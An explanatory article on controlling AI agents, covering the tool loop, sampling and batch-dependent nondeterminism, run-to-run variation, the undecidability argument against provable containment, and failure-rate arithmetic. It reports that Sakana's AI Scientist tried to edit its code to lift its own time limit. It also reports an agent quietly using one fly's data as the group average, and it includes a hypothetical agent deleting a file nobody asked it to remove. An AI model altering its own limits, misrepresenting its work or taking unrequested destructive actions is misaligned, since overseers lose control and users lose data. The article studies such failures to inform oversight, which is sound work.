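# Controlling AI agents that behave probabilistically and act faster than people can intervene

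## What is an AI agent, and what would it mean to control one?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The agent takes an action, such as searching a disk, running a command or sending an email, then uses the result to choose the next one, and repeats this until it reports that the task is done. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle IT requests, and scientists use them to analyse data. Agents are hard to control for two reasons. First, a model chooses its words, and therefore its actions, partly by chance, so nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do on a given run. Second, agents work quickly, sometimes many at a time, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has noticed, assessed and stopped it. The damage can be greater if the agent has its user's passwords.

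The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists only some common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Engineers have a shorter definition, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) heard from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Willison later settled on a similar definition, which doesn't mention a user because one model can already set goals for another.

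### Tokens, tools and the loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it, using patterns learned from an enormous quantity of writing. It handles text as tokens, which are numbered pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, and puts the US Declaration of Independence at 1,695 tokens. Rarer words break into several tokens, according to Anthropic's *Tokens and embeddings*.

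The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. This is called sampling. The text the model has to work from at each step, including what it has written so far, is its context. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can take into account at once.

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the harness, gives it a list of tools and carries out its requests to use them. Each request follows a fixed format that names the tool and fills in the details. Carrying out a request is a tool call, which is one action on something outside the model. Zhu and Cai (2026) summarize the arrangement in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment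 changes." They separate these parts because people use "more agentic" to mean different things. A model's ability doesn't determine its authority to act, so a weak model may have unrestricted access while a highly capable one has none.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and the list of tools into a single text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends it all back. The model works only from this accumulated text. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same design in GitHub's own coding agent, which queries the model once on each pass. The text grows with each tool call, and a single request can set off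 hundreds of them. Once the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

Suppose, then, that a user asks an agent to tidy the Downloads folder on a laptop.

1. The model receives the request and issues a tool call to list the folder's contents. The harness runs it and returns 212 file names.
2. With the names now in its context, the model calls for three subfolders (invoices, photos, installers) and moves 190 files into them. The harness returns a report of success.
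3. Twenty-two files remain, among them "thesis final" and "thesis final (1)". The model issues a command to delete "thesis final (1)" as a duplicate. Success again.
4. The model issues no tool call this time, only a message that the folder is tidy. The harness has nothing left to run, so the loop ends and the user has the laptop back.

The whole sequence, including any reasoning the model wrote, is called a trajectory. Every command in this one worked, but no step checked whether the deleted file was a true duplicate or the only copy with last week's corrections, and the user had never mentioned deleting anything. The user asked for an outcome and left the means to the agent, which is the purpose of using an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list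 all the possible sequences of actions in advance for testing. On another run of the same request, the agent might sort the files by date and delete nothing. Differences between trajectories when the same agent repeats the same task are called run-to-run variation.

A harness can cap the loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example similar to the folder one, in which an agent runs some failing tests, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and then reports. A cap of two tool-using passes would have ended that session before the edit, and would also have saved the thesis in the folder example. By default, there is no cap on passes or spending.

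### What control consists of

The ISO/IEC specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller, human or otherwise, to intervene in its functioning. Controllability requires the system to make its state visible to the controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. Under the specification, a system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute such instructions.

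This sense of controllability suits a machine with an operator at a panel. An agent may finish with the thesis before the operator looks up, so much depends on what people decided before the run and what they can repair afterwards. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the related recommendation that evaluators should judge systems that act on the outside world for recoverability and governability, as well as the qualities they would look for in any AI system. Controllability in this wider sense means that people can bound an agent's behaviour in advance, observe what it does, stop it in time, and undo its effects.

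Bounding makes some actions impossible, whatever the model proposes. The user could have given the agent tools for listing and moving files but none for deleting them. But the agent must be unable to alter the bound. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how, in 2024, the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, though it should have shortened the experiments.

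Observing an agent requires checking its steps as well as its result. At a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies, with a light on and with it off. Its figures passed because they fell within the permitted tolerance. The researchers discovered only when they went back over the steps that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's.

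Whether people can stop an agent in time depends on response time, the interval between the agent's first harmful action and the moment an intervention takes effect. A stop button that takes effect ten seconds after a deletion does not prevent it. Whether people can undo an action depends mostly on what the action was. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, where someone can reschedule after an error, with one that sends emails to outsiders. Actions that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale, are even harder to undo.

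The parts can partly substitute for one another. A user with a good backup can stop the agent late and still recover. If the agent has no delete tool, nobody needs to watch for deletions. But if nobody can reverse an action, such as sending the wrong thesis to the examiners, control depends entirely on the parts that come before it.

Passi and Singh complain that the builders of the agents they have observed focus on intervention, and to some extent on settings, but neglect what people need to know and see to use either. A pause button is no help to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Zhu and Cai likewise warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The same criticism applies to the ISO/IEC definition if its two conditions are read as a checklist, because a system may display its full state and carry out every instruction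 while its operator still doesn't know which instruction to give.

### Repeatable, predictable, reliable, controllable

An agent that did exactly the same thing every time would not necessarily be under control. Treating randomness as the whole problem confuses four different properties.

A system is repeatable if the same input always produces the same behaviour, so an agent that fails a task in the same way every time is perfectly repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs when an agent repeats a task many times. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64.

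A system is predictable if somebody can tell beforehand what it will do. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is entirely predictable, and not much of a smoke alarm. What it lacks is reliability, which in the ordinary sense means doing the job again and again under everyday conditions. A good firework rocket is reliable: light the fuse and up it goes. Nobody can call it back, though, so it is hardly controllable. (Rabanser and colleagues use these words more technically. Reliability is their umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.)

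A machine that rolls dice to decide where to swing its arm is random, but it is controllable if it is locked in a steel box with a window in the side and a power switch on the outside. No one can predict the next swing, but everyone knows that the worst it can do is dent the box, and anyone can switch it off. By contrast, an old payroll program that thirty years of patches have made unintelligible always pays the same sums for the same records, but nobody can work out what it will do with a new kind of record without running it. If it sends real payments as it runs, and nobody can halt or recall them, the program is neither predictable nor controllable.

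MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser by fixed rules, without any randomness. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and how pilots who had too little training and information about it struggled to override it. The failure contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

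So removing chance from an agent's behavior is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. Better models alone don't ensure control either. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through two sets of test tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those models are older than today's, but it remains true in principle that an agent can become better at its job without becoming any easier to stop. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

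### Where the person stands

A person can supervise an agent by approving each action before it happens, watching the agent work with the power to interrupt, or reviewing the record afterwards. Someone who approves actions is commonly said to be "in the loop", and someone who watches and steps in when necessary is "on the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives the terms roughly these meanings. But the terms are used loosely, and Mitchell and colleagues also count people who label data or give feedback as humans in the loop, so it is safer to state what the person does.

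In the folder example, an approval gate shows the approving user the proposed deletion, and the agent waits for an answer. The watching user sees commands scroll past and has a stop button, but deleting a file takes a fraction of a second, so the file has probably gone before the user has read the command. The reviewing user finds the deletion in the log the next morning and looks for a backup. EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the system's output takes effect. With an agent, a person has a separate chance to step in at each tool call, which ends once the call takes effect.

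Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents also produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Reviewing the steps afterwards also takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two U.S. cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, and checking their work meant reading 7,230 words.

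In practice, organisations mix the positions. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60% of the total, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a remedy, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. The case study reports the saving in licence fees but no error rates, so it is not evidence that Dayos assigned requests to the right categories. Still, it is sensible to rely on reversal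 where actions are easy to undo, require approval where they are not, and keep the agent away from the rest.

That works when someone can sort the requests before the agent starts. A longer task may mix harmless and irreversible actions in a single trajectory, in an order nobody chose. Approving actions and watching the agent both require a person who can keep up, and reviewing actions afterward requires that any damage can wait. What must people arrange beforehand if they can't rely on exact prediction or quick human reaction?

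## Why does the same agent act differently when given the same task twice?

The agent in the folder example might delete a file on one run and not on the next. Much of this variation comes from sampling, which is random by design. Switching off that randomness reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it, because rounding errors inside the model depend on how busy the server is, and the files, web pages and tools the agent uses can change between runs. A difference of one token can lead the agent to a different course of action.

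### Sampling and temperature

Before each new token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that the developer or the provider sets. Suppose an agent has written "The second copy should be" and only three next words are possible, "moved" with a score of 2, "kept" with 1 and "deleted" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores, and the probabilities become about 87%, 12% and 2%. The ranking is the same, but the software now picks "moved" more often. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero,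 so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature makes "deleted" rarer, but the word remains possible at any temperature above zero. Another setting, top-p, can exclude it entirely. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 would keep "moved" and "kept", which together hold 91%, and drop "deleted". The model could still destroy the thesis by choosing another word that leads to the same deletion, or by running a command that overwrites the file.

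Even a small chance of a difference at each choice makes two long runs likely to differ. Two runs facing the three words above pick the same one about 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 77% of the time at 0.5. After ten such choices, the chance that the runs have agreed every time is about 0.1% at a temperature of 1 and 7% at 0.5. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that probe software for weaknesses, gives a general limit. If two runs make the same choice with a probability of at most κ at each of L random choices, they agree on all of them with a probability of at most κ to the power L. With κ at 0.99 and 500 choices, that is less than 1%. Two customers of the system in the study had complained that repeating a scan on unchanged code gave a different number of findings.

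The study advises developers to let ordinary code make as many decisions as possible and to treat lowering the temperature as a secondary fix. The formula alone doesn't support that ranking, because halving the chance of a mismatch at each choice helps about as much as halving the number of choices. In the three-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 more than halves that chance. The better argument for ordinary code is that it decides the same way whatever the model's temperature.

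Developers can't always control the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting without returning an error, so a developer who sets it to zero may believe that it has worked. A temperature above zero may also fail to make runs vary. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accessed through a cloud service, behaved almost identically on every run at a temperature of 0.7 until Mehta also set top-p below 1.

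Random choices can be repeated. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. But the same numbers produce the same text only if the model's scores are also the same, and on a shared server the scores often differ between runs.

### Variation at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so should give the same output every time. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, and the number of correct answers ranged from 1,199 to 1,212.

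The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs a vast number of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

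The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models carry out many threads of calculation at once, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the programs normally used to produce text combine the threads' results in a fixed order. To add a hundred numbers, for instance, a GPU can add five groups of twenty in parallel and then combine the five subtotals in a set sequence. When the company multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, all the results were identical to the last bit, even though many threads were running at once. The usual explanation for why the order of addition differs between runs applies to other GPU programs, in which each thread adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes. Results from those programs do vary, because the order depends on which thread finishes first.

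Other customers' requests can also affect an agent's output, which the usual explanation leaves out. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch to make better use of the GPU. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the result. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service. The server would produce the same results if the same batch arrived again, but customers can't see or control what else is in the batch, so the differences look random to them.

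Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variety came from later differences among the 992.

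The company then rewrote the model's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they always add each request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, but it tested the explanation directly by fixing the order of the additions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) also found greedy decoding exactly repeatable when they ran two small models on their own equipment, which fits this explanation.

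The batch-invariant software was slower. In a separate test, Thinking Machines Lab asked a smaller model for 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. The company attributed much of the slowdown to unoptimised code.

A rounding error changes the text only where two tokens have almost equal scores, which is why the Feynman texts agreed for so long. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer 350 requests one at a time, then answer them again while handling about six a second. Typically, the two answers to a request matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed. After that, most differed again almost immediately, because the model was continuing from different words. Longer replies therefore have more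 chances to diverge. Microsoft warns customers of its model service that allowing longer replies generally makes them less repeatable, even with a fixed seed.

Differently worded responses often reach the same answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the server's load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Models that reason at length before answering can vary more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changes in the number and type of GPUs and the batch size caused one small reasoning model's accuracy to vary by up to 9% under greedy decoding, and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

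### From one token to a different trajectory

A small difference in an agent's output can change a tool call, and therefore everything the model reads afterwards, whereas a chatbot that writes "New York City" in place of "Queens" has done no harm.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one case token by token. A coding agent attempted the same task twice at temperature zero. The task was to change the Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. The agent's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The searches returned different text, so the model had different information to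 work from in each run. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program, but the second found the right place and completed the task.

This was one of 60,000 trajectories that the researchers collected, using three models in two harnesses. Each combination of model and harness attempted 500 programming tasks ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at zero. Two runs of the same task nearly always diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at a temperature of 1 and the 56th at zero, a short delay compared with the length of the trajectories.

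In the simpler of the two harnesses, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero also cut the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% to 20.4%, although another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at either setting. The share of tasks solved varied between runs of the whole test at least as much at zero as at 1. A developer who lowers the temperature to make an agent more consistent may therefore get one that solves fewer tasks and is no more consistent.

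Even a model that always gave the same reply to the same text would behave differently if the text changed. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) notes that varying tool results and other feedback can send an agent along different trajectories even when decoding is fully deterministic. A shop might change its prices, a search engine might reorder its results, or a website might take so long to respond that the harness returns an error message. In the folder example, somebody might have downloaded another file between attempts. The first attempt can also change the conditions for the second, since an agent that has tidied the folder will find it already tidy the next time.

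The model can also change without any action by the customer. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* states that changes to the company's systems can affect outputs. It describes a code, the system fingerprint, that comes with each reply and changes when the configuration does. When it introduced the code, OpenAI (2023) expected such changes a few times a year. A customer can see from the code that something has changed, but not what changed or how it will affect an agent's behaviour.

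### What happens when researchers rerun agents

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much of the variation comes from the model alone by using ten simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. Agents built on six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings, ten times each at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs in total. Over ten attempts at a task, an agent used an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tools, depending on the model. When runs diverged, 60% of the first differences occurred in the first two steps.

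Mehta's experiment was larger but narrower, with four models answering 200 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The questions required facts from several paragraphs, which the agents could search for and read. The average number of distinct action sequences in ten runs ranged from 2.3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On a sample of 20 questions at temperature zero, Claude and Gemini followed a single sequence every time, while Llama still averaged 2.3 sequences in five runs. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to how much today's agents vary. Agents can vary even at temperature zero because of how servers do arithmetic, and a better model doesn't change that.

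Agents tend to fail more often on tasks they handle inconsistently. When an agent in Mehta's study followed at most two different sequences on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it followed four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. In Yagubyan's study, runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the sequences of tools were most alike and 61.2% where they were least alike.

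Hard questions could explain much of the link between inconsistency and failure, since they might cause both. Mehta tested this by estimating each question's difficulty from how often the four models got it right. With difficulty taken into account, the link weakened but remained for three of the models, and it disappeared for Claude, the most consistent of the four. Comparing runs may therefore be least informative for consistent agents, which people are more inclined to trust.

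An agent can also be consistently wrong. This happened on 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model, and those questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of runs on customer-service tasks and scored how similar their actions were. Pairs of successful runs averaged 0.95 and pairs of failed runs averaged 0.40, so failures varied more but still had much in common. Agreement between runs is evidence that an agent is right, but it can't rule out a mistake that the agent makes every time.

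The signal is still useful. Mehta simulated a rule under which an agent answers only if three runs agree. Accuracy rose to 87% or 88% for three of the models, which still answered more than half of the questions, but it barely rose for Gemini. Taking the majority answer without the option to abstain added at most two percentage points. The rule triples the cost, and it suits questions better than actions because repeating an action can repeat its effects, such as sending a customer three refunds. For actions, the developer would have to compare runs using simulated tools or stop each run just before anything takes effect.

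Some differences between runs matter more than others. Yagubyan compared the sequence of tools that agents called and the details they filled in for each call, such as search terms and dates. The details varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69 against 0.87 for the sequences, but this variation had no clear relation to success. For example, looking up "alice" instead of "Alice" makes no difference if the address book ignores capitals. The details varied most when the request was vague, as in "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", so clearer instructions are one way to make an agent more consistent.

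Bellibatlu and colleagues gave simulated hospital tasks to agents that could order tests and medicines, and ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. An agent using a small Llama model at a temperature of 0.7 placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them it recorded a different medical code, value or dose, details that can matter a great deal in medicine. In 26 it placed an order on some runs and none on others. The standard scoring did not capture much of this variation, because it marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks.

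The other model varied much less. At a temperature close to zero, its orders differed in only 3 of the 20 tasks in which it placed any. The researchers used two models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and they say their rates don't carry over to other systems. But the problem with the scoring does, because a pass or fail doesn't show which wrong order the agent placed, and a duplicate blood test is a much smaller mistake than ten times the dose.

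A stable average can hide variation in the same way. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) reports that a data-processing system of agents was deterministic on 78% of tasks when rerun, and that its overall pass rates stayed within four percentage points. This is steadier than the agents described above, probably in part because the system tests its code on small samples of the data and retries when something fails, which removes some of the variation from the results. The overall pass rate helps a buyer compare systems, but the person responsible for a particular task needs to know whether it is among the 22% that varied.

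### What repeatability is good for, and why providers seldom offer it

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong. A log records what an agent did, but finding out why usually means running it again with one thing changed. Suppose the owner of the thesis suspects that the "(1)" in the file name prompted the deletion. If the agent's runs were repeatable, the owner could restore the folder, rename the file and run the task once more to check. But when runs vary anyway, one harmless run could be down to chance, so the owner has to compare many runs under each name. Yagubyan points out that variation also makes failures in live systems intermittent, and therefore hard to trace, and makes automated tests pass or fail unpredictably.

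If a provider's computations are repeatable, an outside auditor can also run the same model on the same input and check that it produces the output on record. Without that guarantee, as Xin and colleagues note, third parties can't verify an output by recomputing it, because a mismatch might be due only to how busy the provider's servers were. For an agent, the auditor would also need a saved copy of every tool result to feed back in at the right step, since web pages will have changed and actions such as sending emails shouldn't be repeated.

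Providers have had a good reason not to offer repeatable answers, because a single request for one can slow down every customer in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 845 tokens a second for ten requests. Adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh required a repeatable answer, the server had to use batch-invariant kernels for the whole batch, and the total dropped to about 415. The researchers suggest that such slowdowns may be why repeatable operation has mostly stayed in debugging and verification. They add that creative work benefits from variety, though this is an argument for letting customers choose. A customer who controls the seed could change it for a new draft and keep it for a replay.

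Newer methods make output repeatable with less slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens the fast way. For requests that need repeatable output, the server then rechecks the tokens in a fixed order and redoes any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to standard shapes and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the standard response time, while batch-invariant kernels more than double it. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that output varies because software switches between kernels according to batch size. By fixing that choice in advance, they got repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. But their method needs tuning for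 each type of traffic, and can be about four times slower with settings meant for another type.

Slower output is therefore a weaker excuse for not offering exact replay than it was in 2025. A harder problem is that the guarantee from Xin and colleagues applies to one model on one configuration of hardware and software. A company that serves millions of people replaces its chips, updates its software and retires its models. To promise exact replay, it would have to keep old configurations running for as long as a customer might need them. OpenAI never made that promise. In 2023 it offered a seed setting that would make outputs "mostly" identical, and it now marks both the seed and the system fingerprint as deprecated, which means that developers should stop relying on them.

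Organisations that run open-weight models themselves can serve them with SGLang or vLLM, two widely used programs that both have an optional repeatable mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built theirs on the Thinking Machines kernels. An engineer can replay an agent's run exactly if the run used the repeatable mode and a fixed seed, and every tool result was saved. Most customers of hosted models can't do this, so they have only the log to work from when an agent deletes the wrong file.

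## How far can an agent's behaviour be predicted or steered in advance?

Even if a provider removed every source of chance, people could be sure of an agent's behaviour only in situations they had already tried, and an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. An engineer who can replay a run exactly can find out why an agent deleted a file, but the replay doesn't show what the agent will do with the next folder. There are also too many possible situations to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and an agent's context is often far longer and includes tool results that don't exist until the run is under way.

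Similar inputs do not reliably lead to similar behaviour in language models, so testing some texts is not enough to be sure how a model will handle others like them. By contrast, an engineer who knows how far a shelf sags under 10 and 12 kilograms can be fairly sure about 11. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 easy questions. Each question had four versions that differed in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. On one question about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions wrong in 11 of 324. Someone who had tested only those three would have expected few errors on the fourth.

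Familiar wording can also mislead a model. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a riddle even though the researchers had changed its key condition.

### Can anyone prove that an agent is safe?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that no program can inspect every possible agent before it runs and correctly report whether it will ever do harm. Such a program would be the ideal way to prove an agent safe, since testing can't cover every input. They write about a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person, but their argument relies very little on intelligence and not at all on chance.

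The argument starts from a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s, that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong either way. This question, known as the halting problem, is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. The rest of the argument turns a question about harm into a question about stopping.

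1. Suppose a checker exists that always finishes and correctly reports whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program at all and build a larger one around it. The larger program first runs the original in isolation, where it can't affect anyone. If the original ever stops, the larger program then does something harmful.
3. The larger program does harm if the original stops, and otherwise does none. The checker's verdict on harm would therefore reveal whether the original stops.
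4. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist.
5. A superintelligent machine could run any program that a computer can run, would take the state of the world as its input, and would have at least one harmful action available. The impossibility therefore extends to it.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as preventing the machine from acting when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. Since that requires the checker, they conclude that nobody can compute it. They also cite Rice's theorem, which generalises the result. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. (Properties of a program's text, such as its length, are easy to check.)

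The proof in the first four steps is sound, but it rules out only a single method that works for every program. It may still be possible to prove how a particular program will behave. For example, it is easy to show that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will delete no files. Developers who want a guarantee can design a program so that its behaviour is easier to prove. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers do this, using formal verification, for safety-critical jobs such as scheduling trains. They object that the method works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't do its job under those restrictions.

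That objection is stronger against the model than against the whole agent. Nobody can analyse a large language model in this way, but the harness is ordinary software. If its only tools list files and move them without overwriting anything, an engineer can show that no tool call will delete a file. The guarantee depends on the harness working as designed, and it covers only deletion. "Harm" has no such exact definition, and moving a thesis to a folder where its owner will never look may be as bad as deleting it.

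The definition of containment is also unusually demanding, because it requires that the checker never block a harmless program. Without that condition, a safe checker is easy to write: it can block everything it can't prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, though it may block many useful ones. The theorem shows that no checker can avoid both kinds of mistake. How many harmless programs a cautious checker would block is a practical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

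The theorem does not cover all agents. If a harness allows at most 50 passes through the loop and puts a time limit on each, the agent always stops. Every possible sequence of replies and tool results could then be checked in principle, though there are far too many to check in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to ordinary software. People use smartphones without any proof that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. The researchers doubt that such practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and they may be right. Confidence in present agents has to come from experience of how often things go wrong, as it does with phones.

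### Three sums about failure rates

Tests can show how often an agent does something, but not what it will do on a particular run. Three short calculations show the uses and limits of a failure rate.

Suppose that an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful mistake at each action, and that the actions are independent, which means that a mistake at one makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one action safely is 0.999, and the chance of getting through 1,000 is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. The agent therefore has about a 63% chance of making at least one harmful mistake. In general, for a failure chance p and n actions, the chance of at least one failure is

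1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the same agent, the result is about 10% for 100 actions and 99% for 5,000, so a rate that looks negligible for one action can be unacceptable over a week's work.

A developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that an agent's chance of failure was as low as 0.1%. An agent that fails one time in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 with a probability of 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%, so a perfect record only just excludes failure rates above one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three, which says that after n tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million actions would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. An agent that passed all 3,000 tests could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000, which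 would give it a 63% chance of at least one failure in its next 1,000 actions.

The third calculation concerns repeated success. An agent that completes a task on 90% of runs will complete it eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8). A payroll department that needs the task done eight times a day would therefore get through a day without failures less than half the time. But the chance that at least one of the eight runs succeeds is 99.999999%, which may be good enough for a mathematician who needs only one correct proof and can check which attempt is correct.

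Researchers use two measures with easily confused names for these situations. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

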